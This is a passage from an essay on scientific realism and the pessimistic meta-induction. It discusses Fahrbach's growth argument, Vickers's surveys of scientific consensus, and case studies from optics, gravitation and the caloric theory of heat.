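An obvious difficulty is that scientists rarely test a theory once they have accepted it. Fahrbach, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, answers that they test it incidentally whenever they use it. Chemists make new substances for many reasons, and each new substance is a weak test of the periodic table, because it has to break down into the known elements. By 2013 the Chemical Abstracts Service, which catalogues known substances, had recorded 75 million. Geologists track the continents by satellite to learn how fast particular plates move, but their measurements would also have exposed a serious error in plate tectonics.

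The argument has two important gaps. First, Fahrbach excludes fundamental physics. Quantum theory and special relativity have both made extremely accurate predictions, yet he thinks one can argue that they contradict each other, in which case at least one is successful and false. The restriction is reasonable, but it removes the theories that structural realists and their critics mainly disagree about. Worrall's challenge, for example, concerned only fundamental theories.

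The second gap is that Fahrbach has no worked-out measure of success, as he admits, and relies on an intuitive sense of which theories are the best. This matters in cases like geology, where many geologists believed until the 1960s, within his period of stability, that continents stay in place. Fahrbach could reply that this theory had only ever been moderately successful. But without an independent measure, nobody can tell whether that is true or whether people judge the theory that way because it failed.

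### Whether earlier scientists could have argued the same way

K. Brad Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, argues that present scientists only appear to have an advantage. Earlier scientists could have claimed the same advantage, just as they could have made Doppelt's claim. The arithmetic supports Wray because the formula contains no date. With the same doubling time, a realist in 1890 or 1950 could also have said that about 94% of all scientific work had been done in the previous 80 years. Such a realist would have been wrong about some of the best theories of the day.

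Fahrbach has two replies. First, the earlier realist would have lacked a crucial premise, because it was not yet true that the best theories in all fields had been stable together for decades. Someone looking back from 1890 would have seen physicists give up caloric and biologists give up the fixity of species. Second, Wray begs the question. The 1890 argument failed because scientists later overturned some theories. Inferring that our argument will fail too means projecting those failures onto theories with far better evidence, which is the step in dispute.

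The first reply is better, and Fahrbach's own restriction strengthens it. He leaves out fundamental physics when he assesses today's theories. If we also leave it out for 1890, the most successful claims of the time would include that organisms consist of cells, that microbes cause infectious diseases and that there had been an ice age, all of which have lasted. An optimist in 1890 who made the same exception would have been right about most things, though wrong to think that the continents don't move. Wray's objection is strongest for fundamental physics, where Fahrbach doesn't defend optimism.

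Measuring age by work also helps the pessimist in one way. If growth continues at the same rate, scientists will do as much work in the next 20 years as in all of history so far, so about half the tests that present theories will have faced by the late 2040s are still to come. Fahrbach considers a similar objection, that the difference between our evidence and that of 1900 will look tiny to someone in 2100. He answers that whether the difference is large enough to block an inference cannot depend on when one asks. But he has no general theory of how large it must be, and he leaves it to the pessimist to show it is too small. Florian Müller objected in 2015 that this shifts the burden of proof unfairly and postpones the question to the future.

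Müller also argues that later work yields less per paper, so the growth in articles exaggerates the growth in knowledge. There is some evidence for this. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses economists' finding that the number of people working on transistors had grown eighteenfold since 1971, while the density of transistors on a chip kept growing at 35% a year. It also points out that this compares a percentage with an absolute number, and that the number of transistors per chip rose exponentially, much like the number of researchers. According to the essay *science is getting harder*, physicists seem to regard the 1910s to 1930s as their field's best era. Chemistry and medicine did better after 1950 than before, but with many more scientists.

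If Müller is right and twice as many papers bring only about 1.4 times as much evidence, then evidence doubles every 40 years instead of every 20, and the last 80 years account for 75% of it instead of 94%. Laudan's examples would come from roughly the first fifth of science instead of the first twentieth. This weakens Fahrbach's argument but does not defeat it. Only a much steeper decline in evidence per paper would do that. For example, if evidence had arrived at a constant rate for 400 years, the last 80 would account for just a fifth of it.

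The number of important discoveries can also fall without a fall in the number of tests. In his later paper, Fahrbach measures some of the evidence directly. Palaeontologists described 1.1 new genera of dinosaur a year between 1824 and 1969, and 14.8 a year between 1990 and 2005. Atomic clocks have gained about one decimal place of precision per decade since the 1950s. Scientists can keep testing old theories against such data even if the data lead to few new theories. One would expect few revolutionary discoveries if the main theories were right, but also if scientists had stopped looking for alternatives.

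### Polls about realism itself

The PhilPapers surveys, which David Bourget and David Chalmers run, ask professional philosophers for their views on standard questions. In 2009 about 75% accepted or leaned towards scientific realism and 12% towards anti-realism. In 2020 the figures were about 72% and 15%. Norton's list of rival doctrines suggests that the respondents may not all have had the same view in mind.

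In a study published in 2020, James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén put more specific questions to 1,798 researchers in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science. Natural scientists tended to be more realist than social scientists or historians and philosophers of science. More surprisingly, people who endorsed the pessimistic induction were no more likely than others to endorse anti-realism. Perhaps they saw it as a reason to be cautious about some theories but not to give up realism, or perhaps few people base their view of realism on the arguments. In either case, a majority for realism is weak evidence that realism is true. Knowing the evidence for their theories doesn't give scientists special knowledge of what a theory's success proves.

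### Consensus as a test of permanence

Peter Vickers would rather ask scientists about particular claims. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), he proposed that a claim is safe from being overturned once at least about 95% of the relevant scientists are willing to state it as fact, provided their community is large, international and diverse. He reasons that scientists have collectively weighed the evidence in more detail than any philosopher could, and that they reach this level of agreement only when the evidence is overwhelming.

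The diversity requirement is meant to deal with cases like continental drift. From the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss drift as hopeless, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A poll of only American geologists might have found a near-consensus for a false claim, but a worldwide poll would have been more likely to show the disagreement.

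The test requires measuring agreement, which proved difficult. Coda Story describes an early trial in which Vickers asked colleagues about the colour of grass, expecting them to agree. Some argued that colour is not an objective property of grass, and the dispute over wording left the data almost useless.

Vickers, Adamo and colleagues report a much larger attempt in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. In June 2023 they wrote to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, nearly always through an academic at the scientist's own institution. The survey asked for a response to one statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The team chose this statement because they expected strong agreement and wanted to see what a solid consensus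 looks like when measured this way.

The survey received 6,807 answers. Its response rate of 33.9% was high, since comparable surveys had reached between 7% and 25%. Overall, 93.2% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed, so agreement on one of the most secure claims in recent medicine fell just short of 95%.

Lack of expertise doesn't explain the shortfall, because 93.5% of the physicists agreed. The wording probably explains part of it. Only 78% agreed at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and the team suspected that scientists there had trouble with the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". About six months later the team asked 577 of them, in Spanish, whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 143 who answered, 142 agreed and one was neutral. The two groups of respondents were not identical, but when rephrasing a question can move the result by some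 21 percentage points, it is very hard to attach significance to the difference between 93% and 95%.

Nonresponse is another source of doubt. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 respondents but dropped after a reminder, and the totals imply that only about 89% of the remaining 2,302 agreed. If reluctant respondents are less likely to agree, the two thirds who never replied may be even less likely to.

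Even the same answers can yield different scores, depending on whether pollsters leave out neutral answers or count them as a failure to agree, and whether they give "strongly agree" more weight than "agree". Vickers and colleagues therefore advise against asking whether a claim has passed a fixed percentage. They suggest using the COVID-19 result as a baseline, so a claim with about 93% agreement on a similarly worded question would count as having a solid consensus. This is a sensible polling method, but it gives up the definite threshold that Vickers proposed in 2022.

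In February 2024 Vickers used the same method to ask astrobiologists whether life of at least a basic kind is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe. Of the 44.6% who responded, 86.5% agreed. That is only about seven points lower than for the virus, although nobody has observed such life. The two results don't conflict, because calling something likely is a weaker claim than stating it as fact. But the percentage alone tells us little about how secure a claim is, because it depends so much on the question.

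A deeper objection is that scientists may not have reached agreement independently. If most of them believe a claim because they read it in the same textbooks, thousands of votes add little to the evidence of the few who tested it. Vickers and colleagues reply that scientists legitimately rely on one another's judgment, and that narrow panels of specialists can become echo chambers. Both points are fair, but they concern whether it is reasonable to trust a consensus now, whereas Vickers's criterion is about what will happen to it later.

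That would require a record of past claims that met the criterion, and such a record is necessarily short. Around 1890, nearly all physicists would probably have stated as fact that light waves travel in an ether. Vickers can reply that physicists were then few and mostly European, so the case does not count. But that leaves mainly the communities of the last several decades, whose agreed claims have had little time to fail. The polling network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, although its organisers were still looking for permanent funding, according to Linköping University (2025). If they find it, later researchers could check which of today's agreed claims have lasted.

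## Case studies of equations that survived their theories

Structural realists think that in a scientific revolution, physicists usually abandon a theory's account of what exists but keep its equations. In their view, counts and polls miss this because they treat a theory as a single item that scientists either keep or abandon. Structural realists most often cite the change in the theory of light between the 1820s and the early twentieth century.

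### From an elastic ether to the electromagnetic field

When Fresnel began to study light in the 1810s, most physicists thought it consisted of particles. They explained *diffraction*, the bending of light around an obstacle, by a force near the obstacle's edge that deflected passing particles (Stemeroff, *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure*, 2022). Fresnel treated light as a wave, with every point on an advancing wavefront acting as the source of a new small wave. He calculated the light at any place by adding up the small waves that reach it, which reinforce one another where they arrive in step and cancel where they arrive out of step.

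Fresnel submitted this method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1818, and Poisson predicted the bright spot by applying it to the shadow of a round disc. All points on the disc's rim are equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the small waves from around the rim arrive there in step. The calculation requires waves that can reinforce and cancel one another, but it does not depend on what they are waves in.

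Fresnel's view of the medium came from his later work on polarisation. Light that has passed through certain crystals behaves differently depending on the orientation of a second crystal in its path. He concluded that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, whereas sound in air vibrates along it. A medium can carry such transverse waves through its interior only if it resists sideways shearing, as solids do and fluids do not, so the ether had to be an elastic solid. Awkwardly, this solid also had to fill all of space without noticeably slowing the planets.

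In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell worked out equations for electric and magnetic fields and found that the equations allowed waves, which also vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. He calculated the speed of these waves from electrical measurements, and the result was within about 2% of the measured speed of light. He concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. Maxwell still believed in an ether, and Stemeroff describes one theory in which he pictured atoms sitting in holes in it. Most physicists gave up the ether only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Since then they have treated the fields as existing without any medium.

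### Poincaré, Duhem and Worrall on what remained

Poincaré responded to the idea of the "bankruptcy of science" at a physics congress in Paris in 1900. He said the public saw "ruins accumulated on ruins" and concluded that theories were futile, a scepticism he considered superficial. In his 1902 book he wrote that theories "do not entirely perish, and of each of them something remains" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's translation). His main example was Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, which physicists could also derive from Maxwell's theory. For Poincaré, the equations express a relation between one thing and another. People had called the thing motion and now called it electric current, but he thought both names were only images of objects that will always be hidden from us. He held that the relations were real and that we could know nothing beyond them.

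Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, reached a similar view in 1906. He divided a theory into a *representative* part, which consists of the experimental laws and the mathematics that organises them, and an *explanatory* part, which describes the hidden mechanism. He argued from the history of optics and mechanics that physicists carry much of the representative part into the next theory and drop the explanatory part. Duhem saw theories mainly as instruments, but he also thought physics was moving towards a "natural classification", in which the relations between laws match real relations between hidden things. He took novel predictions as the sign that a classification was natural. He had already connected the survival of mathematics with the kind of success that realists now emphasise.

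Worrall revived this position in 1989. He argued that the continuity between Fresnel and Maxwell was "one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, 2007). On his account, the success of Fresnel's theory was no miracle, because it was right about the structure of light, though quite wrong about its nature. Worrall's claim is about what we can know. James Ladyman proposed a stronger version in 1998, which holds that structure is all there is.

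Votsis states in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism* that Poincaré and Worrall take a structure's survival as a sign that it is true, or approximately true. For this argument from history to work, the cases have to show both that structure survived and that truth is the best explanation of its survival.

### One equation derived twice

Suppose light passes from air into a flat piece of glass. The *plane of incidence* contains the incoming ray and the line perpendicular to the glass. The light vibrates at right angles to this plane, and so parallel to the surface. Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular, and *r* the angle between the ray inside the glass and the perpendicular. By Snell's law, n₁ sin i = n₂ sin r, where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of air and glass, which measure how much each slows light down. Let the incoming wave have amplitude 1,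 the reflected wave R and the transmitted wave T.

Fresnel's derivation runs as follows:

1. The ether does not slip at the surface, so its displacement is the same on both sides: 1 + R = T.
2. The energy that arrives equals the energy that leaves. The energy a wave carries is proportional to the ether's density, the wave's speed and the square of its amplitude. Fresnel assumed that the ether is equally stiff everywhere but denser in glass, which makes this energy proportional to n times the square of the amplitude. Allowing for the slant at which each beam meets the surface, n₁ cos i (1 − R²) = n₂ cos r T².
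3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives n₁ cos i (1 − R) = n₂ cos r (1 + R).
4. By Snell's law, n₁ and n₂ are in the ratio of sin r to sin i. Substituting these and solving for R gives R = −sin(i − r)/sin(i + r).

In Maxwell's theory, which Hendrik Lorentz applied to reflection in 1875, the amplitudes are strengths of the electric field:

1. The electric field along the surface is the same on both sides: 1 + R = T.
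2. The magnetic field along the surface is also the same on both sides. In each wave the magnetic field is proportional to n times the electric field, since glass and air hardly differ magnetically. Its component along the surface points the opposite way in the reflected wave, so n₁ cos i (1 − R) = n₂ cos r T.
3. Replacing T with 1 + R gives the equation in Fresnel's third step, and the result follows as before.

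The minus sign means the reflected wave is upside down relative to the incoming one. For light that vibrates in the plane of incidence, both theories give an amplitude of tan(i − r)/tan(i + r), apart from a sign that depends on convention. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude. When light strikes glass of index 1.5 at 45°, r is about 28.1°, so the glass reflects about 9.2% of the light that vibrates at right angles to the plane and about 0.85% of the light that vibrates in it. A physicist in 1823 would have calculated the same percentages as a physicist today.

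The two derivations share more than their result. Multiplying Maxwell's two conditions together gives Fresnel's energy condition exactly. Fresnel's premises therefore remain true in Maxwell's theory if we read "amplitude" as the strength of the electric field. Maxwell's theory leaves out the moving solid and its greater density in glass.

The solid ether was a hindrance. When light vibrates in the plane of incidence, part of the displacement is perpendicular to the surface. An unbroken solid ought to move equally on both sides in this direction too, or it would tear or overlap. But in Fresnel's solution this part of the displacement is n² times larger on the air side, or 2.25 times for this glass. He got the right formula only by ignoring this requirement. In Maxwell's theory the electric field makes exactly the same jump, but there the jump doesn't imply a tear or overlap.

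In the 1830s James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann reached the same formulas by assuming that the ether is equally dense everywhere but varies in stiffness. Step 2 then gives the tangent formula for vibrations at right angles to the plane of incidence. They concluded that light vibrates perpendicular to the direction Fresnel had assigned it, but their predictions of brightness matched his. In Maxwell's theory the electric field behaves like Fresnel's displacement and the magnetic field like theirs. Two incompatible accounts of the ether led to the same equations, which physicists kept. This is better evidence for Worrall's view than the survival of a single formula, because the success did not depend on either account.

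### Newton's law as a limit of Einstein's

Worrall concedes that such exact survival is unusual. More often, an old equation reappears as an approximation that holds under certain conditions. Niels Bohr made this a rule for building quantum theory. Under his *correspondence principle*, quantum models should reduce to classical ones when the number of particles is large.

Newton's law of gravitation is the standard example. It can be written in terms of a *potential*, Φ, a quantity defined at every point in space whose slope gives the acceleration of a falling body. *From Grounding to Stabilisation* (2026) gives the two conditions under which this potential emerges from curved spacetime: bodies must move much more slowly than light, and the size of Φ divided by c², the square of the speed of light, must be much less than 1. The derivation has four steps:

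1. In general relativity, clocks run more slowly near a mass. In a weak field, they slow by a fraction equal to the size of Φ/c².
2. A slow body on the straightest path through this slightly curved spacetime accelerates at a rate given by the slope of Φ, just as in Newton's theory.
3. Einstein's field equations reduce to ∇²Φ = 4πGρ, where ρ is the density of matter and G is Newton's constant. This equation already belonged to Newtonian physics.
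4. Outside a sphere of mass M, at distance d from its centre, the solution is Φ = −GM/d. Its slope is GM/d², the inverse-square law.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, Φ/c² is only about 2.5 parts in 100 million, so the main correction that general relativity makes to Newton's equation for Mercury's orbit is also small, roughly one ten-millionth of the Sun's pull. The correction turns the orbit by 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians each time Mercury goes round, where M is the Sun's mass, a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and e measures how elongated the orbit is. These turns of about 0.1035 arcseconds add up over the roughly 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century to the 43 arcseconds that Newton's theory leaves unexplained.

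Whether Newton's equation is a good approximation therefore depends on the period considered. Gyenis (2025) points out in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* that the equation describes the solar system adequately over ten years but not over a million. At 43 arcseconds a century, the error in the direction of Mercury's orbit would grow to about 119° in a million years.

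The case is also less favourable to structural realism than the optical one, because some of Newton's errors were in the mathematics. The equation ∇²Φ = 4πGρ does not include time, so a change in the Sun's position would alter the potential everywhere at once. In Einstein's theory, the change spreads at the speed of light. Someone in 1846 who believed only Newton's equations, and had no opinion about forces, would still have believed in instantaneous influence. Structural realists can reply that they claimed only that the equations were approximately true, and that the delay hardly matters for planets. This is fair, but full realists make the same reply about ontology, and critics have pressed them to say what "approximately" means.

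*From Grounding to Stabilisation* makes a related complaint, that structural realists have no precise test for when two structures count as the same. It proposes measuring continuity by which quantities and relations stay fixed as physicists extend a theory to new conditions. This gives a clear answer for Newton's law, which holds as long as the speeds and potentials are small. The test can therefore measure how much of an old theory survived. However, nobody in 1846 could have known that Φ/c² was the quantity to watch, so Le Verrier could not have used the test to predict where Newton's law would fail.

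### Whether structure can be separated from nature

Psillos argued in the 1990s that much more than equations survived in the case of light. Fresnel's derivation starts from claims that light vibrates sideways, that it carries energy and that none of this energy disappears at the surface. These claims describe what light is like, and Maxwell accepted all of them. Without them, the sine formula is just trigonometry and doesn't describe anything in particular.

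He even argued that Fresnel's word "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field. But Worrall had already argued in 1989 that realists miss the point when they try to show that abandoned terms referred to something, because an elastic solid and an immaterial field are radically different things, whatever we call them. The history of the words supports Worrall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the ether has more in common with the field than modern atoms have with the indivisible particles of antiquity, yet physicists dropped the word "ether" and kept "atom".

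Psillos's deeper objection is that a thing has no nature over and above its structure. When physicists explain what mass is, they describe how it resists acceleration and how it figures in the law of gravity. They learn more about what mass is by learning more laws, without ever switching from describing its structure to describing its nature. If so, the advice to believe in structure and suspend judgment about nature has no clear content. A structural realist who follows it might end up believing everything a full realist believes.

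The structural realist can answer with Fresnel's own case. Physicists kept the weaker claim that something varies at right angles to the ray and that the square of its amplitude gives the brightness. They gave up only the stronger claim that a solid moves from side to side. We can therefore distinguish what survived from what did not in the case of light, but this distinction is not between relations and natures. To call the ether a solid is to say that it has a density and a stiffness and resists shearing, and equations can express all of this too. Fresnel's mistake was therefore to posit further structure that his predictions did not need. On this reading, the important distinction is between what the predictions needed and what they did not, as selective realists hold in general.

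Newman (2006), in *Beyond Structural Realism*, develops this difficulty into a trilemma, arguing that each of four versions of structural realism becomes empiricism, becomes full realism or is so abstract that it is trivial. Someone who believes only in the retained equations, as a summary of the measurements, is an empiricist. Adding enough interpretation to say what the equations are about leads back towards full realism. The charge of triviality applies best to formal versions that use the Ramsey sentence, which replaces a theory's theoretical terms with "there is something that". Newman concludes that old theories are related to new ones in several ways, and that a realist has to work out the relation case by case. The examples here support this conclusion, since Maxwell's theory contains Fresnel's formulas exactly and Einstein's contains Newton's law only as a limit.

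### Whether survival is a sign of truth

If physicists deliberately build old equations into new theories, the equations' survival may be merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice" (Psillos, quoted in Stemeroff).

This explanation fits Einstein better than Maxwell. Einstein required his theory to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak, and used this requirement to fix a constant in his equations. It is therefore unsurprising that the inverse-square law survived, although nobody had built the 43 arcseconds into the theory. Maxwell built his equations from what experimenters had learned about electricity and magnetism. He didn't start from Fresnel's formulas for reflection, so a preference for familiar mathematics doesn't explain why his theory led to the same formulas.

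Van Fraassen has a different explanation. He agrees that science accumulates structure, but he takes this to be structure in the observable phenomena. Anyone can measure how much light a glass surface reflects at each angle. Fresnel's formulas fit those measurements, so any later theory of light had to yield the same percentages. On this view, we can explain why the formulas survived without assuming that they also describe something unobservable.

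One of Fresnel's results makes this harder to accept. When light inside glass strikes the surface at a low enough angle, none of it escapes. The angle *r* then has no real value, and the formulas for R give complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Fresnel took these to mean that reflection shifts the wave out of step, by different amounts for the two directions of vibration. He calculated that two such reflections at about 54.6° in ordinary glass would turn light that vibrates along a straight line into light that vibrates in a circle, and experiments confirmed it. The formulas still worked where their original interpretation no longer made sense, which one would hardly expect if they merely summarized measured percentages.

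Van Fraassen can reply that he always took accepting a theory to involve believing that it fits all observable phenomena, including those nobody has yet observed. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why formulas for partial reflection also worked for total reflection. He denies that science has to provide such an explanation. The example therefore raises the same dispute as the no-miracles argument, over whether success needs an explanation, and case studies cannot settle it.

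Gyenis shows how much continuity someone could accept without believing in anything unobservable. He defines a theory's *empirical structure* by which situations it can distinguish. Take two boxes of gas with the same pressure, temperature and volume. Classical thermodynamics gives them the same description, while statistical mechanics, which tracks the particles, can distinguish them. The reverse never happens, because no two boxes have the same particle motions and different temperatures. Gyenis claims that later theories in physics have always kept every distinction that earlier ones successfully drew, and have usually added more. He infers that future physics will preserve the distinctions that present physics draws. This optimistic induction is compatible with the pessimistic one, since physicists can abandon a theory's whole ontology and still keep its distinctions.

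Gyenis also gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue, and Shech found no such reason in the pessimistic meta-induction. Physicists value the ability to tell situations apart, and they are very unlikely to discard a theory if they would lose some of that ability. Gyenis illustrates the historical premise but does not prove it, though he says he knows of no clear counterexample. The main limitation is that his claim is so weak that a new theory could satisfy it by preserving every distinction while replacing every equation. And if the pattern continues because physicists insist on it, that is not evidence that they have correctly described the structure of anything unobservable. His induction supports van Fraassen's reading more than Worrall's.

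Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, seeks a position between the two. He argues that structural realists look for structure in the equations of one favoured theory, when they should look for what all the successful rival descriptions have in common. His main example is the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky in a precise statistical pattern. The standard model of cosmology explains this pattern using dark matter, but theories that modify gravity can produce a comparable one by a different mechanism. Profumo thinks we should believe in the pattern, and in the discrepancies between visible matter and gravity found in other observations, while suspending judgment about dark matter particles. Unlike van Fraassen, he regards such patterns as objective constraints that any adequate theory must satisfy.

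The proposal would have worked well in optics. In 1840, the common content of Fresnel's ether theory and MacCullagh and Neumann's was the set of formulas that Maxwell's theory later reproduced. A physicist could have identified it without knowing about electromagnetic waves, which is an advantage over methods that depend on hindsight. But physicists can only compare the rivals they have thought of, so Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives remains. It is also unclear how much the proposal differs from van Fraassen's view, because Profumo counts two models as equivalent if the available data cannot distinguish them, so whatever they share beyond the data plays no part in the test.

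### Equations that did not last

Case studies of survival are as open to biased selection as Laudan's list, and some equations with real successes have failed. The Titius–Bode rule, which misled Le Verrier about Neptune's distance, is a formula with no ontology. It puts the planets at distances of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵐ times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with m = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. Uranus, discovered in 1781 after the rule was published, fits m = 6 well, with a predicted distance of 19.6 and an actual one of about 19.2. Astronomers then found Ceres, the largest asteroid, close to the predicted distance of 2.8, but the rule fails badly for Neptune. A structural realist can say that the rule was an isolated pattern, not part of a unified theory. That restriction is reasonable, but it means that being purely mathematical does not protect a claim from refutation.

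Stemeroff's counterexample comes from within the theory of light. Fresnel's formulas describe what happens at a surface, but connecting them with an experiment requires an account of how light interacts with matter. Fresnel died before completing one. Augustin-Louis Cauchy then developed Fresnel's idea that the spacing of particles in matter affects the ether, and derived a modified wave equation, which implied that every substance bends higher-frequency light more. But in 1862 Leroux found that a prism of iodine gas bends red light more than blue. Maxwell used a different wave equation, in which atoms have natural frequencies of vibration, and experiments later confirmed the result. Stemeroff concludes that the same symbols may survive in a new theory without representing the same thing, because the framework that connected them with the world has changed.

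Even here, the structural realist can answer the charge that nothing survived. Cauchy's formula for the refractive index survived as an approximation, although the wave equation from which he derived it did not. Maxwell's formula for the index, applied to light whose frequency is far below an atom's natural frequency, expands into a series of the same form as Cauchy's. This is why Cauchy's formula works for ordinary glass and fails for iodine gas, which has natural frequencies within the visible range. The formula's survival does not, however, answer Stemeroff's main point, since a formula can approximate how much light bends without correctly describing the process that bends it.

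Outside physics there are often no equations to retain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of structural continuity from chemistry. Chemists who believed in phlogiston grouped burning, breathing and the conversion of heated metals into powdery residues as a single kind of process, and regarded the smelting of ore as its reverse. Antoine Lavoisier replaced phlogiston with oxygen but kept this classification. Chemists could also reinterpret the older tables showing which substances combine most readily. So structure need not be mathematical, and some of it survived even from phlogiston theory, a notorious failure on Laudan's list.

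But this reply does not extend to many of the most durable claims. In medicine, the discovery that particular bacteria cause particular diseases has lasted. A doctor who believed only that something stands in some regular relation to cholera would have missed the useful part, that a particular bacterium causes it. Structural realists can limit their view to fundamental physics, where Worrall's challenge applies and ontologies have changed most. Medicine would then not count against them, but their induction would rest on a handful of theory changes, and the equations survived unaltered in only some of those.

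## Case studies of success from discarded ideas

Selective realists can believe in more than a theory's equations. Kitcher and Psillos also accept its working posits about what exists, such as the bacterium that causes cholera. Historians can check their view because it implies that if a theory made a successful novel prediction, the assumptions that produced the prediction should have survived, at least approximately.

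### How to identify a working posit

In *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, Votsis quotes Kitcher's 1993 distinction between working and presuppositional posits. *Working posits* are the things scientists refer to in the reasoning they actually use to solve problems. *Presuppositional posits* are "those entities that apparently have to exist" if that reasoning is to be true. For example, the calculation of Fresnel's bright spot doesn't involve the ether, though waves seemed to need something to travel in. Kitcher classed both the ether and caloric as presuppositional and thought that history counts against only posits of that kind.

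Psillos proposed a more exact test in 1999, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Suppose that a hypothesis H, together with other hypotheses H′ and some auxiliary assumptions A, entails a prediction P. H is indispensable if it meets two conditions:

1. H′ and A do not entail P without H.
2. No other available hypothesis that is consistent with H′ and A could replace H without loss. A replacement must have independent support and must not have been contrived to fit P.

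Lyons objected in 2006 that the second condition is irrelevant, because having a replacement for an assumption doesn't change the fact that scientists used it. The condition is also vague, since Psillos does not specify when the replacement has to be available. Lyons would credit every assumption that scientists actually used in the derivation. This is simpler, but it makes realism much easier to refute, because scientists often use assumptions they don't need.

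Vickers and Mario Alai repaired the test by changing the second condition. In their version, H deserves no belief if it contributed only by entailing a weaker claim, H\*, that would have been enough for the same step. Suppose a traveller believes that a wizard makes every train run on time, and she correctly predicts that hers will arrive at 9.04. She used her belief about the wizard only to infer that every train runs on time, so her success is no evidence for wizards. Since H entails H\*, the question of when the alternative became available does not arise. Alai defends the condition as a form of Occam's razor, on which we should assume only the weakest hypothesis sufficient to explain an effect.

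It is hard to know how far to weaken a hypothesis. The traveller's belief also entails that her own train will arrive at 9.04, which is weaker still and yields the prediction trivially. Alai's principle rules this out because a prediction doesn't explain itself, but the test then depends on a judgment about what explains what. Vickers noticed that the weakening might continue until only mathematical structure remained, which would turn the selective realist into a structural realist. Alai denies that it must go that far. In 2014 Dean Peters objected that the test doesn't account for unification. If one hypothesis yields ten predictions, applying the test may replace it with ten small premises and lose what connected them.

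### Caloric and the speed of sound

According to the caloric theory, which Antoine Lavoisier developed from the 1770s, heat is an almost weightless fluid. Its particles repel one another, are attracted to ordinary matter and cannot be destroyed. Physicists gave the theory up around 1850, after James Joule had shown by experiment that heat and mechanical work can be converted into each other.

The theory's best claim to a novel success is Pierre-Simon Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound, which corrected an earlier one by Newton. With modern figures for air at 0°C, it runs as follows:

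1. Sound consists of travelling compressions. The square of its speed v equals the rate at which the air's pressure P rises with its density ρ.
2. Newton assumed that the temperature of the air stays constant. Pressure is then proportional to density, so v² = P/ρ. This gives 280 metres per second, about 15% too low.
3. Laplace assumed that the compressions are too quick for heat to escape. The compressed air therefore warms up, and its pressure rises more steeply by a factor γ. This is the ratio of c_p, the heat that warms the air by one degree at constant pressure, to c_v, the heat that does so at constant volume.
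4. So v² = γP/ρ. For air γ is about 1.40, which gives the correct speed, 331 metres per second.

Caloric appears nowhere in these steps, and Psillos concluded that the success did not depend on it. But Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, argues that beliefs about caloric were central to the theory's successes. Laplace explained the warming by supposing that compression releases caloric, and no other theory of the time had a plausible explanation. Votsis recounts that Poisson then derived a general law that PV^γ, where V is the volume, stays constant in gases that neither gain nor lose heat. Chang points out that Poisson's derivation assumed that caloric consists of particles that repel one another.

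Poisson's law, however, follows from a much weaker assumption:

1. When a gas changes slightly, the heat it takes in is the sum of two amounts: what the change in pressure would require at fixed volume, and what the change in volume would require at fixed pressure.
2. The temperature T, measured from absolute zero, is proportional to PV. The two amounts are therefore c_v T dP/P and c_p T dV/V, where dP and dV are the small changes.
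3. If no heat enters or leaves, the amounts add up to zero, so dP/P + γ dV/V = 0.
4. If γ is constant, it follows that PV^γ is constant.

The caloric theory entails the first step. If the pressure and volume of a gas determine how much caloric it contains, small changes in that quantity add up in just this way. But modern thermodynamics entails it too, since the heat a gas takes in equals the rise in its internal energy plus the work it does. Vickers and Alai's test gives these results:

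| Assumption | Did the prediction need it? | Do physicists still accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound compressions are too quick for heat to escape | Yes | Yes, as a very good approximation |
| Small amounts of heat add up as in the first step | Yes | Yes |
| γ is constant | Yes | Yes, for air at ordinary temperatures |
| Pressure and volume determine how much heat a gas contains | No | No |
| Heat is a fluid of particles that repel one another | No | No |

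Chang is right that Poisson used caloric, which would be a counterexample on Lyons's criterion but not on the revised test. Although Laplace might never have thought of the correction without believing in caloric, that concerns how he discovered it, and experimenters already knew that air warms when compressed.

Psillos also credits the caloric theory with the law that when a hot body and a cold one mix, the hot one loses as much heat as the cold one gains. Chang replies that scientists established this law independently of the caloric theory, so it isn't one of the theory's successes. Votsis thinks it matters little whether the theory deserves the credit, because the law has survived either way. He also raises a difficulty for his own structural realism. Experimenters can measure every quantity in the surviving equations, including the equations for sound, so the equations' survival is equally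 good evidence for van Fraassen's view that science accumulates only the structure of observable phenomena.

Sadi Carnot's work on steam engines in 1824 is less easy to classify. He thought that caloric drives an engine by passing from a hot body to a cold one, as water drives a mill by falling, and that none of it is lost. From this he argued that no engine can do better than an ideal, reversible one. His conclusion has survived although the premise is false. An ideal engine that takes 100 joules of heat from a boiler at 373 kelvin, with a condenser at 273 kelvin, turns about 27 joules into work and passes on only 73. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius proved the conclusion from a different premise, that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one by itself. Clausius's premise is not just a weaker version of Carnot's, so the test of Vickers and Alai applies less neatly here.

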